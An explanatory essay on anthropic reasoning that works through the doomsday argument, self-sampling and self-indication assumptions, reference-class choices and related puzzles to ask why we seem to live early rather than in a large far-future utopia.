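# Why We Do Not Seem to Live in a Far-Future Utopia: Observation Selection Arguments and Updateless Decision Theory

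## The observation and why it is puzzling

Anthropic reasoning is the part of philosophy and probability theory that deals with evidence about oneself, such as the fact that one exists, is human, or lives in this century. Such evidence is easy to misread because observers can only report from places and times that have observers in them. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, illustrates the problem with the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example of fishing with a coarse net. If the net lets through every fish under six inches, a catch of a hundred larger fish is no evidence that the pond has no small ones. Bostrom calls this kind of bias an observation selection effect when it arises because somebody has to exist to observe anything.

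One piece of evidence of this kind is our place in history. Many people hope, and some plan, for a future in which humanity survives for a very long time, grows enormously and lives well. A history in which far more people live after us than before us is a large future, and it is a far-future utopia if those later people live very well. A small future is a history in which few people live after us, for whatever reason. We seem to be early, which means living before the large future, or at a time that would come before it if it happens. (The second half of the definition matters: people whose civilisation dies out within a century are early too.)

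The puzzle comes from four claims, each of them plausible when taken alone:

1. Humanity's long-term plans have a fair chance of success.
2. If they succeed, almost all observers live in the large future.
3. We should expect to be typical observers.
4. We seem to be early.

These do not contradict one another. Somebody has to live at the beginning of a large future, and it might be us. But anyone who expects the plans to succeed, and expects to be typical, should also expect to see that large future around them, and we do not. Olum, in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, derives a similar clash from our not belonging to a civilisation that spans the galaxy. A forum post, *Are we probably in the middle of humanity?*, asks how likely we would be to live among the first 1/10^38 of everyone if the future held 10^50 people. It also raises the reverse question, since if humanity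 ended in the next few years, we would be among the last 5% of all humans, and perhaps that should make us suspicious as well.

One can doubt the plans, deny that anyone should expect to be typical, or even doubt that we are early, as do people who suspect that we live in a simulation. One can also keep all four claims and accept that our position is very unusual. The claim about where most observers would live is the hardest to doubt, since it is close to arithmetic.

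### How many people, so far and to come

About 117 billion people had been born by 2022, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, and the projection for 2035 is 118.8 billion. The estimate is uncertain because nearly half of those births, 55 billion, come from before the year 1, when there were hardly any population records. For that whole period, the Bureau assumes 80 births a year per 1,000 people. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* applies two other methods to the Bureau's older data and gets 93 billion and more than 140 billion. A self-published recalculation, *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), has a median of 66 billion. Its author objects that the Bureau's birth rates imply a life expectancy of 10 to 12 years, and found no documented population whose life expectancy stayed that low for long. The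 objection looks fair, but the puzzle does not depend on which estimate is right, because the future population could be so large that a factor of two in the past makes little difference.

In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) first makes a cautious estimate of the number of future lives, assuming humanity never leaves Earth. At 11 billion lives per century for a million years, a reasonable natural lifespan for the species, there would be a little over 100 trillion lives, roughly a thousand times the number of people who have lived so far. If humanity settled the Solar System, the total would be around 10^27. The expected number across all the scenarios is on the order of 10^30, though Newberry warns that this figure depends on several simplifying assumptions and is less robust than the estimate for Earth.

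Whether such a future has a fair chance is a matter of judgement. Newberry finds that experts mostly put the risk of human extinction in the next hundred years between 1% and 20%, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of around 50% for an existential catastrophe over the long term. Humanity could avoid catastrophe without reaching a utopia, but these estimates are compatible with a substantial chance of reaching one.

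### Three questions

Arguments about being early often conflate three different kinds of question: how large the future will be, where in history we are, and what we should do.

Someone who could see all of history from outside could state the size of the future without mentioning us, but we may not be able to work out where in history we are even from a complete description of the world. Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment about Mr Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1, then one hour in Room 2, and he cannot retain memories for any significant time. Posters in both rooms explain the whole arrangement, so he knows all the general facts about his world but not which room he is in. If he reasons as though the present moment were a random one out of his three hours, he should give Room 1 a probability of two thirds.

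What to do depends on values as well as on the probability of a large future and when we live. Two people may agree about both of those facts and still choose differently because only one of them cares about people who do not exist yet. This distinction matters most for the argument that we are early, so the future is probably small, so long-term plans are worth little. The argument contains two separate inferences. Someone can accept that being early is evidence for a small future and still deny that the plans lose their value, or doubt the evidence and reject the plans for some other reason.

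### Prior, likelihood and Bayes' rule

Inferring from our early position that the future will be small relies on a standard rule of probability, usually illustrated with urns. Ćirković's *Forecast for the Next Eon* describes two urns that look alike. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You draw a ball at random from the urn on the left, see the number 7, and have to judge which of the two urns it came from.

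The prior is the probability you give to a hypothesis before you see the evidence. Here it is one half for each urn. The likelihood is the probability that the evidence would turn up if the hypothesis were true, so it is 1/10 for the urn with ten balls and 1/1,000,000 for the other. Bayes' rule is to multiply each prior by its likelihood and then divide by the sum of the products, so that the new probabilities add up to one:

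P(ten balls, given a 7) = (1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.99999

The calculation is often quicker with odds. You are 100,000 times as likely to draw a 7 from the small urn as from the large one, so odds of 1 to 1 become odds of 100,000 to 1. Even if you had started with only a one-in-a-thousand credence that the left urn was the small one, you would end up about 99% sure of it.

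The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods. Drawing a 7 from a million balls is very improbable, but so is drawing any other ball, and one of them has to come out. If both urns held a million balls, the 7 would not be evidence for either. Similarly, the rarity of early people in a large future is not by itself a reason to doubt that future. It is a reason only if our being early is more probable under some rival hypothesis.

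As far as anyone knows, nobody drew us from a group of people the way someone drew the ball. Any likelihood for "I am early" therefore needs a further assumption, and the disagreement in this field is largely about what that assumption should be.

### Observers and how to count them

An observer is anyone who can notice and reason about their own situation. For simplicity, each person counts here as one observer. An observer-moment is a short stretch of one observer's experience, and we can count these instead of whole lives. Ćirković prefers to count observer-moments because future people may live far longer than we do, and counting lives would include an immortal only once.

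Under Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly drawn from a set of observers who actually exist, called your reference class. Bostrom's initial statement of the assumption leaves open who belongs to this class, and the answer can change the result. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight your credence in each possible world by the number of observers in it whom you might be. The two assumptions can be combined, using SIA to weight the worlds and SSA to reason about your place within each one.

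Self-sampling is most convincing when the number of people is fixed. In Bostrom's Dungeon, the world consists of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and every prisoner knows this. Bostrom concludes that each prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. If they all bet on blue, ninety of them win, compared with an average of fifty if they all toss coins. 90% is also the only shared probability that does not expose them to a set of bets on which they are certain to lose money as a group. For Bostrom, nobody needs to have assigned the cells at random, and the prisoners could have been in them since the beginning of the universe.

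The problem is harder when the number of observers is uncertain. *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?*, an introductory essay based on Bostrom's book, gives an example with two rooms. Each room will hold a girl or a boy, depending on its own fair coin flip. You wake up in one of the rooms and find that you are a girl. How likely is it that the other person is a girl too?

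Suppose you use only the fact that at least one girl exists, and not the fact that you are one. Three equally likely cases remain, and one of them has two girls, so the probability of two girls is 1/3. Now suppose each room has a number on the wall, behind a curtain. If you look and see that you are a girl in room 1, the probability of two girls rises to 1/2. Seeing a 2 would also raise it to 1/2. So before looking, you would believe 1/3 while knowing that you were about to believe 1/2. For the same reason, it is true that somebody had to be early, but this does not resolve the puzzle, because it leaves out the fact that you are that person.

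Self-sampling avoids the inconsistency. The world with two girls has a prior of 1/4, and in it you were certain to be a girl. The worlds with one girl have a combined prior of 1/2, and in those you had an even chance of being the girl. The products are equal, so the answer is 1/2 with or without the curtain. If rocks replace the boys, you were certain to be a girl in every world with a girl, because rocks are not observers. The weights are then 1/4 and 1/2, and the answer falls to 1/3. If chimpanzees replace the boys, the answer is 1/2 or 1/3, depending on whether chimpanzees belong in the reference class. Adding SIA to the version with rocks doubles the weight of the two-girl world, because it has twice as many observers, and brings the answer back to 1/2.

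### Two worlds and two plans

A simpler case than real history is enough to compare the arguments. Suppose there are only two ways things could go.

| World | Early people | Later people | All people | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 billion | none | 100 billion | 1/2 |
| Large | 100 billion | 99,900 billion | 100,000 billion | 1/2 |

Both worlds contain the same 100 billion early people, which is roughly the number of births so far. Large has 100 trillion people in total, which is Newberry's Earth-bound estimate and modest by the standards of this literature. Only one person in a thousand is early in Large, while everybody is early in Small. Early people see the same things in both worlds, so they cannot tell from what they see which world they are in.

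We assume that whatever one of the early people chooses, all of them choose. Real generations cannot do this, but the assumption removes bargaining and free-riding, which would only complicate the argument.

Plan A reduces each early person's welfare by 1 unit. If Large is true, it gives b units to each later person, but in Small the sacrifice benefits no one. If the early people knew that Large was true and added up everyone's welfare, the plan would be worth carrying out if b exceeded 100/99,900, or about a thousandth of a unit. They do not know this, so the minimum b they should require depends on how probable they think Large is, and perhaps on what they infer from being early.

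Plan B starts from a 10% chance of Large, rather than the even chance used for Plan A, and raises it to 11%. The 10% and 11% figures are the chances before anyone takes their own place in history into account. The increase adds one per cent of 99,900 billion people in expectation, or 999 billion, which is about ten times the number of early people. Unlike Plan A, which changes how well people live but not how many there are, Plan B changes how many people there are likely to be, and therefore how unusual the early people should expect their own position to be.

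## How self-sampling turns being early into evidence for a small future

Self-sampling supplies the missing likelihood of being early, so we can repeat the urn calculation with people in place of balls, which gives the doomsday argument. According to Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, the physicist Brandon Carter had the idea first but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie published the first clear account in 1989.

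### From being early to a probability of 1 in 1,001

Suppose Small and Large each have a prior of one half, and the reference class is everyone who ever lives. The priors are based only on ordinary evidence, such as the risk of wars, epidemics and asteroids, not on your own place in history.

1. In Small, all 100 billion people are early. A random person is certain to be early, so the likelihood is 1.
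2. In Large, 100 billion people out of 100,000 billion are early, so the likelihood is 1/1000.
3. Bayes' rule combines these with the priors:

P(Large, given that you are early) = (1/2 × 1/1000) / (1/2 × 1/1000 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/1001

Odds that started at 1 to 1 are now 1,000 to 1 against Large. Learning your exact birth rank, say that you are the 60 billionth human, would not change this. That rank has a probability of one in 100 billion in Small and one in 100,000 billion in Large, so the ratio is still 1,000. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, uses the same two totals and gets the same answer, though he rejects the argument. The general rule is to take each total that is at least as large as your birth rank, divide its prior probability by that total, and rescale the results to add up to one.

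The rule also works for a range of possible totals. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) starts from a prior that gives every order of magnitude equal probability. After the division, the probability that the total will reach some large number is roughly the number of people so far divided by that number. The total has about a 10% chance of reaching ten times the number of people so far, and about a 0.1% chance of reaching a thousand times as many.

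Leslie stresses that the argument shifts probabilities and does not predict doom. Someone who began 99.9% sure of Large would end up at about even odds. The shift can still overturn a confident opinion. In Bostrom's example, the total number of humans is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and a prior of 5% for the smaller total rises to about 98%. Leslie does not see this as a reason for despair, and hopes that people who think the danger greater will do more to reduce it.

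### Gott's version, which reasons from elapsed time

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a different version that needs no prior. If nothing is special about the moment when you observe something, you have a 95% chance of observing it during the middle 95% of its existence. At the start of that stretch, one fortieth of its existence is over and 39 times as long remains. At the end, the time remaining is 1/39 of the time elapsed. So with 95% confidence, the thing will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its current age. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it had stood for eight years. By his rule, it would stand for between ten weeks and 312 years more, and it fell 20 years later.

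For humanity, the answer depends heavily on whether we count years or births. If our species is 200,000 years old, the rule gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Bostrom recommends counting births instead, because the population has grown so much that a random person from our history so far is more likely to have lived late in it than early. With 60 billion births so far, the range is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more births. Large, which corresponds to about a million more years on Earth, is well within the range in years but far outside the range in births.

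Ignoring the prior is a serious flaw. Bostrom imagines someone whose group plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight, with the explosives already in the truck. That person should not expect Stonehenge to last at least another century just because it has lasted thousands of years. We also know a good deal about the risks to humanity, so we cannot simply ignore that knowledge when we apply the rule.

The rule also neglects a selection effect. Suppose an alien visits Earth at a random time in its history and happens to find humans. A long human history makes that encounter more likely, which compensates for the low chance of arriving so early in it. Lacki shows that the alien would learn nothing about our future from our present age. An alien who kept searching until it found a civilisation would have reason to expect a short history, because it was certain to find one eventually. We did not visit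 our own species from outside, so neither case settles what we should think about our future.

Lacki's title comes from a parable about another weakness. A student asks how many people are yet to be born. The teacher counts 109 billion births so far and reasons that, as Copernicus taught, we should not expect to be at the centre of things, so there is only a 5% chance that we are in the middle 5% of history. The teacher concludes with 95% confidence that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion, but could be zero or countless trillions.

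If our position in history is random, this Noonday argument is as valid as Gott's. Gott leaves out the two ends of history, the teacher leaves out the middle, and anyone else could leave out some other 5%. So a confidence interval that happens to exclude a long future is not much of a reason to doubt one. Lacki acknowledges that the parable does not refute Leslie's version, because that version does not depend on the beginning of history being special. Even people who knew only how far they were from the midpoint of history would have to divide the prior of each total by that total, because any exact position is less probable when there are more positions.

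### Nobody was ever ignorant of living early

After you draw a ball from the urn but before you look at it, you can ask what you expect to see. But you never knew the general facts about the world without having some idea which century you lived in, so it is less clear that "I am early" had a likelihood of 1/1000 for you.

Bostrom does not think that real ignorance is necessary. Suppose a man draws a 7 and insists that the chances of the two urns are still fifty-fifty. You can ask what probability he would have given to a 7 if he had known that the urn held ten balls but had not yet looked at his ball. If he says one in ten, and one in a million for the urn with a million balls, he has committed himself to the usual answer, even if he never paused before looking.

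To argue the same way about history, a supporter of the doomsday argument has to describe a state of ignorance in which you don't know your birth rank and find the self-sampling likelihoods reasonable. Learning your rank must then leave you with exactly the information you have now. Bostrom considers a case in which scientists find evidence that we are one of a million similar species, so you have no idea of your rank among all observers. Later evidence shows that we are alone and that your rank is about 60 billion.

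This does not work, because you knew all along that you were about the 60 billionth human. You could have divided your credence among our species' possible places in the million while giving yourself only one place within the species. Learning that we are alone would then have given you no evidence about how many humans come after you. Bostrom calls this a loose end and leaves open whether someone will find a better scenario. The prisoners in his Dungeon example can be in a position of not knowing the colour of their cells, so it is natural for them to use the proportion of blue cells. Someone who does not find that natural in the case of history can, so far, refuse to do it without contradicting themselves.

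### When long lives count against a hypothesis

Self-sampling can also count observer-moments. Under the strong self-sampling assumption, you reason as if your present moment were drawn at random from all the observer-moments in the reference class. On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik prefers this version because the boundaries of a person are fuzzy, and because you seem twice as likely to find yourself in a life that lasts twice as long or runs twice as fast.

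With this change, longer lives for later people lower the likelihood of being early. If everyone in Large lived equally long, that likelihood would still be 1/1000. If the later people lived ten times as long as the early ones, it would fall to about 1/10,000, even though the number of people would be the same.

If we count years of experience instead of people, even a future with no further births can be improbable. Suppose the first 100 billion people live for 50 years each, which comes to 5 trillion years of experience. If the last 8 billion of them discover how to live for 80,000 years, the total rises to about 645 trillion, and only 5 trillion of those years are like the ones we know. Living in one of those years is therefore evidence against the discovery, by about 129 to 1. Counting people would give no such evidence, because the number of people is the same either way.

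The same argument applies to a single life. Say you are 30 and wonder whether you will die at 80 or live to 80,000. If your present moment is a random one from your own life, the chance that you would be under 80 is 100% in the short life and one in a thousand in the long one. Your youth is then strong evidence against an extremely long life. However, this depends on a reference class that contains only your own moments. If it contains everyone's, and only you would live to 80,000, your extra years add almost nothing to the total and the evidence practically disappears. It returns if a large part of humanity would live that long too.

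### Numbers of people, not how well they live

The calculation does not depend on welfare. To see what follows, we can split the possible futures into four, each with a prior of 25%. The small utopia has 100 million later people, and both large futures have 99,900 billion, as in Large.

| Future | Likelihood of being early | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction soon | 1 | 25% | 50.0% |
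| Small utopia | 0.999 | 25% | 49.9% |
| Large utopia | 0.001 | 25% | 0.05% |
| Large dystopia | 0.001 | 25% | 0.05% |

Being early is equally strong evidence against the large dystopia and the large utopia, and hardly any evidence against the small utopia. The chance of reaching one of the two utopias stays very nearly at its original 50%. The argument should even reassure someone who fears an enormous future full of misery.

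Nor does a small number of later births require a catastrophe. If humanity shrank until only 100,000 people were born each year, it could last for another million years and add just 100 billion births. We would then be in the first half of all humans, and the likelihood of being early would be 1/2, which is a very mild penalty for a million years. Bostrom lists a shrinking population among the conclusions that fit the argument as well as early extinction does. (He also mentions an infinite future population, in which case everyone is infinitely early and it is unclear what the argument means.)

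Tomasik points out that intensity makes no difference either. If we are about halfway through all the observer-moments there will ever be, but the later ones are far more intense, most of the happiness and suffering still lies ahead. The same is true if the future contains a great many animals that can suffer but do not count as observers. He doubts that the animals change much, since it would probably take many observers to create and maintain so many of them. The argument would then be indirect evidence against a future with that many animals, unless the number of animals per observer rose a lot.

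### Who belongs to the reference class

The calculation so far counts every later person as somebody you might have been. If no later person counts, everyone in the reference class is early in both worlds, so the likelihood of being early is 1 in each and the credence in Large stays at 1/2. If one later person in a hundred counts, the likelihood of being early in Large is about 1/11 and the credence in Large falls to about 1/12. So the choice of reference class can move that credence anywhere between 1/2 and 1/1001 without any new evidence about the future.

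This did not worry Leslie, who thought you could choose the class to suit your question, just as you can decide where red ends and orange begins when counting the red balls in an urn. To learn about the future of humans with two arms, you count humans with two arms.

Bostrom replies that this leads to contradictions. If the class is everyone born on or after the day you were born, you are among its first members, so you should expect humanity to end almost at once. Leslie answered that the prior probability of extinction in any given week is tiny, which would make the conclusion harmless. But the prior is supposed to come from evidence about the world, and it stays the same whichever class you choose. If you think that humanity has a 25% chance of ending before 2100, and that people who know who discovered the structure of DNA will exist for exactly as long as humanity does, then treating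 yourself as a random draw from all humans gives a different updated probability than treating yourself as a random draw from the people who know this. The two probabilities cannot both be right, since the two groups end together.

Neal considers this dependence the main reason to reject the argument. Whether descendants with computers in their brains still count as human looks like an ethical judgement, which should not affect whether they will settle the galaxy. He also imagines archaeologists discovering 100 billion unknown people in ancient China. This would raise the smaller of the two possible totals, and the odds on a total of 100 trillion would improve from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. It seems strange that the prospects of space travel should depend on such a discovery. A defender can say that this is what it means for birth rank to be evidence, but the dependence on an ethical judgement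 is harder to explain away.

One could even sample intellectual communities instead of people. The past had many separate communities, while today there is arguably just one, and a galactic civilisation with good communications might also have just one. Neal observes that if we sample communities, our position makes a galactic future more probable.

#### A class without our distant descendants

Bostrom prefers a narrower reference class. In a passage that Tomasik quotes at length, he argues that people in the far future may have different beliefs, ask different questions, and think with brains or machines that work quite differently from ours. Putting all their observer-moments in the same class as ours is a strong assumption that a reasonable person can decline to make. Without it, the argument would still have some force against a future with huge numbers of people in states very like our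 own, but much less against one in which humanity continues in some other form.

Tomasik objects that narrowing the class throws away evidence. He imagines two hypotheses that are equally likely at first:

- Hypothesis 1 has 10 minds, of which 9 are human and 1 is a superintelligent AI. Three of the humans are called George.
- Hypothesis 2 has 100 minds, of which 50 are human and 50 are superintelligent AIs. Twenty-five of the humans are called George.

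You are a human called George. Among all minds, the probability of being a human called George is 3/10 under hypothesis 1 and 25/100 under hypothesis 2, which gives odds of 6 to 5 in favour of hypothesis 1. If you count only humans, the probabilities are 3/9 and 25/50, which gives odds of 3 to 2 in favour of hypothesis 2. The second calculation uses your name as evidence, but not the fact that you are human.

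This shows that the choice of class matters, but I do not think someone who prefers a narrow class has to accept the first answer. The 9/10 and 1/2 chances of being human assume that you might have been one of the AIs, which such a person denies. They do still need to explain why you might have had another name but not another kind of mind. Tomasik later wrote that he probably rejects self-sampling altogether.

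#### A class with other civilisations in it

A wider reference class can also weaken the argument. Suppose both worlds contain the same 100 million billion aliens, and the class includes them all. Early humans are then a tiny fraction of observers in either world, and the 99,900 billion later humans in Large hardly change that fraction. The likelihood of being an early human is therefore nearly equal in the two worlds, and the credence in Large stays close to 1/2.

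But the aliens may face the same dangers as we do. If we do not know how many civilisations survive for long, being early is evidence that few of them do. Tomasik calculates the effect for civilisations that have either as many people as we have had so far or a thousand times as many. If every possible proportion of long-lived civilisations is equally likely to begin with, the odds against ours being one of them are about 6 to 1 (a chance of about 14%), compared with 1,000 to 1 for a single civilisation. He found that the physicists Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin had published the same analysis under the name "universal doomsday". The odds are much worse if the prior makes it likely that most civilisations die young.

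### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal proposes to do without a reference class. Under his full non-indexical conditioning, you use all your evidence, down to the most trivial memory, but you express it as the fact that somebody with exactly these memories exists. You leave out the claim that this person is you.

Each early person has a minute chance of having exactly your memories, but later people have none, because they would remember a different century. The probability that somebody has your memories is therefore about 100 billion times that minute chance in both Small and Large, because each contains the same 100 billion early people. Since the likelihoods are equal, the credence in Large stays at 1/2.

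Neal argues that a detailed description of a person can replace the statement "this person is me", even though leaving that statement out lost information in the example of the girls in the two rooms. A person with your age, hair colour, schooling and tastes in food is almost certain to be unique, so a fact about that person is effectively a fact about you. The method usually gives the same results as self-sampling combined with SIA, which also cancels the doomsday argument, so most objections to SIA also apply to it.

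### Successors who are not conscious

Perhaps our successors will be numerous and powerful but not conscious. If only conscious beings are observers, a civilisation of unconscious machines could fill the galaxy without adding anyone to the reference class. Being early would then not be surprising, since all observers would live before the machines took over.

Being early is compatible with a vast future civilisation of machines that have no experiences, but that civilisation would not be a utopia, because nobody in it would be living well. Suppose we add a third world, Unconscious, to Small and Large. It has the same 100 billion early people, followed by such machines, and each world has a prior of one third. Being early is certain in Small and Unconscious but has a probability of 1/1000 in Large, so the credence in Unconscious rises from a third to almost a half. Someone who accepts self-sampling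 and thinks such machines are possible should therefore treat being early as evidence for a future with them.

Whether the machines fall outside the class is uncertain. Tomasik thinks they would probably engage in anthropic reasoning, at first using what humans had written about it, and that might be enough to make them observers. But they could also apply rules that humans had programmed into them without observing anything, and he cannot imagine being one of them. The explanation works only if being an observer requires experience as well as the ability to reason about one's own situation.

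### Should self-sampling make you a solipsist?

Lacki's more general objection is that if self-sampling makes large future populations improbable, it should make large past and present ones improbable too. Solipsism is the view that you are the only conscious being and that everyone else is an illusion. If solipsism is true, you were certain to be you, but if the roughly 100 billion other people are or were real, you had only about one chance in 100 billion of being you. So somebody who gives solipsism a prior of one in a billion should, after conditioning on who they are, be about 99% sure of it. Counting moments instead of people makes this worse, because the most probable hypothesis is then that only your present moment exists.

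Lacki also gives what I think is the best reply, that the solipsistic hypothesis is too vague because it has to specify who the only conscious person is. Suppose there are at most two people, Anna and Ben, with a probability of 1/4 that only Anna exists, 1/4 that only Ben exists, and 1/2 that both exist. You then learn that you are Anna. The probability of learning this is 1 if only Anna exists, 0 if only Ben exists, and 1/2 if both exist. That leaves equal weights of 1/4 for Anna alone and 1/4 for both, so the probability of solipsism is still 1/2.

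The same reply does not work for Large. There could have been a world with only Ben in it, but no history could contain only the later people, because they need early people to come before them. Being early therefore remains evidence for Small even after we have dealt with solipsism.

The remaining complaint is that the argument can be absurdly confident. Some estimates put more than 10^50 people in a future spread across many galaxies, and the factor against such a future would be around 10^40. No observation is that reliable, so if astronomers found such a society, Lacki says, we would have to conclude that they had faked the data. A supporter can soften this by allowing that self-sampling may be the wrong method. With a 10% credence that it is wrong and that being early is no evidence, the probability of Large is about 5% instead of 0.1%. It would still be about 5% if Large contained 10^50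 people. Tomasik recommends some allowance like this because many thoughtful people disagree about anthropic reasoning.

### Freak observers

Bostrom's main reason for keeping self-sampling despite these problems is the existence of freak observers. In a sufficiently large universe, chance alone will produce minds with every possible set of experiences, for example when particles in a cloud of gas happen to form a working brain. Somebody will then observe any given result whatever the laws of nature are, so the fact that somebody has observed it is no evidence for any theory, and science becomes impossible. Self-sampling solves this problem because most observers are not freaks, so a random observer would probably see what is really there.

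For this to work, a reference class has to be larger than the set of observers with exactly your experiences, because they may all have been misled in the same way. Neal points out that it does not need to be much larger. The class of early humans is enough, since most of them are not freaks and most of their measurements are roughly correct. So science gives us a reason to adopt self-sampling, but no reason to include our distant descendants in the class. Bostrom's narrower class works, and so does Tomasik's universal class, though in Tomasik's the freaks may weaken the doomsday argument as the aliens did, by outnumbering all of humanity in both worlds. Leaving out unconscious successors makes no difference to the problem, because the freaks are conscious and remain in the class.

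Neal's own method has more difficulty with an infinite universe. It works if a person with exactly your memories is much more likely to exist when your observations are correct than when they are not. In an infinite universe, such a person is certain to exist either way, so your memories are no longer evidence for anything. Neal estimates that there are at least 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of human memories. Even if every star in the observable universe had a planet full of people, there would be only about 10^42 observers over its whole history. Duplicates of you are therefore very unlikely unless the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. He thinks it safer to settle the puzzles for a finite universe first, since an infinite one would also upset ordinary ideas about decisions and ethics. That approach is reasonable, but some cosmologists think the universe is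 infinite, and if they are right, his solution is incomplete.

Lacki instead separates your credence about which world is real from your credence about where you are within each world. When you learn that you are early, your credence that you would be early if Large were true rises from 1/1000 to 1, but your credence in Large stays at 1/2. In a simplified universe with freak observers, the method correctly favours a theory on which some observers evolved naturally, because a freak's surroundings usually dissolve at once and yours have not. But he concedes that this evidence is far too weak if freaks outnumber everyone else by as much as some cosmological theories predict. The method also needs a rule for dividing the credences about your location among different versions of the same theory, and the only clear justification he can give for his rule is that it produces the right answers.

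## Giving more weight to worlds with more observers

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights worlds by how many observers they contain. If you were more likely to exist in a world with more people, your existence is evidence for Large, and it exactly cancels the evidence against Large from being early. Someone who accepts SIA can therefore agree that being early counts against Large by 1,000 to 1 and still end up with even odds between Small and Large.

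### How the two shifts cancel

The calculation treats your existence and your position as separate pieces of evidence.

| Stage | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After taking into account that you exist | 1/1001 | 1000/1001 |
| After taking into account that you are early | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Large has 1,000 times as many people as Small, so SIA multiplies the odds of Large by 1,000. This step has to leave out what you know about when you live. Accounting for your early position then divides the odds by 1,000, which returns them to their original value.

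The same thing happens with any other numbers. SIA multiplies the prior of each world by its total population, and self-sampling divides it by the same total, which leaves the original prior. A 10% chance of Large, as in Plan B, stays at 10%. Equivalently, both worlds contain the same 100 billion early people, so each contains equally many people you might still be.

The choice of reference class also doesn't affect the result. If only one in a hundred later people is included, Large has 1,099 billion observers. SIA then favours Large by about 11 to 1, and being early counts against it by the same ratio, so these cancel. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, imagines a coin that decides whether God creates ten humans, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. With SIA, each of the ten humans should give each outcome a probability of 1/2, whether or not chimpanzees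 count as observers.

Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, credit Dennis Dieks with first using the assumption against the doomsday argument, in 1992, though they say he did so not very transparently. Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page showed in 1994 that the assumption exactly cancels the doomsday argument, and Paul Bartha and Chris Hitchcock seem to have found this independently. Bostrom, who rejects the assumption, later named it. Olum then responded to its critics' objections.

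### Is your existence evidence of anything?

SIA would be ad hoc if the only reason to accept it were that it avoids an unwelcome conclusion. Olum's case for it starts from another coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You wake up in one of the rooms. Under self-sampling, you should think heads and tails equally likely until you see your room number, then become 99% sure of heads if it is ten or lower. Under SIA, you start 99% sure of tails, and seeing a number that low makes heads and tails equally likely.

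To decide between these, Olum compares two experiments that draw on a large pool of volunteers. In one, the experimenter tosses the coin and picks ten people at random if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You are 100 times as likely to be picked if it lands tails, so finding yourself in a room is strong evidence for tails. In the other, she has promised you a place however the coin lands, and picks only the rest at random. Taking part is then no evidence about the coin, and a low room number is strong evidence for heads. Nobody disputes either answer, so the question is which experiment is more like coming into existence.

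Olum argues that our situation must resemble the experiment without the promise, because everyone in God's rooms can reason in the same way. If the experimenter promises you a place and a thousand people take part, at least 990 of them cannot reason as you do. To apply self-sampling's answer to humanity, you would have to think that you were bound to exist but most other people were not. A critic can reply that neither experiment is much like real life, since people do not wait in a pool before they are born.

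Another of Olum's arguments does not need a pool. Suppose you know that tails produces ten billion people and heads produces some smaller number, which you also know. Under self-sampling, the probability of heads before you look at your room number is 1/2 even if heads produces a single person, but it drops to zero if heads produces nobody, because your existence then proves that the coin landed tails. Under SIA, the probability shrinks gradually to zero as the number of people produced by heads falls, which seems more reasonable.

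Self-sampling also appears to give people strange powers. Olum describes a nearby star with a 90% chance of becoming a supernova, which would do great damage but leave survivors. Humanity firmly resolves to found space colonies if and only if the supernova happens. If the colonies would multiply the total number of humans by 1,000, self-sampling lowers the chance of the supernova from 90% to less than 1%, even if the star has already exploded and its light is still on the way. SIA brings the chance back to 90%. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković replies that backward influence in time is contradictory only if the earlier event could lead to something that prevents the later event that influenced it, and that nothing in such stories does this. This reply shows that the consequence is consistent but doesn't make it easier to believe.

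### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA has strange consequences of its own. Leslie gave the example of a theory on which planets form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy. The Sun turns out to be at about that distance, which seems to support the theory. But SIA initially favours a rival theory on which planets form everywhere, because that theory implies more observers. Finding out where we are then favours the first theory by the same factor, so if the two theories began with equal priors, they end up equally probable.

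Olum accepts this. He says that if half the galaxies had planets everywhere and half had them only in the special zone, finding yourself in the zone would not tell you which kind you were in. Ćirković objects that SIA itself was the only reason to doubt the successful theory in advance. Whoever is right, the cancellation is the same as with Small and Large, so a supporter of SIA must accept it in both cases or neither.

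Bostrom's best-known objection, the Presumptuous Philosopher, concerns a case in which nothing cancels the extra weight given to worlds with more observers. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates that they consider equally plausible. On one, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the other, a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely.

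The extra people in Large all live later than you do, so you know that you are not one of them. The philosopher can't rule out being one of the extra people in the larger universe because, as Bostrom and Ćirković point out, he may know his place in the human species but does not know his place among all observers in the cosmos. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, argues that the doomsday argument works even for someone who doesn't know their birth rank. If so, the philosopher would have a reason to be less confident after all. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, argues that Monton's construction fails.

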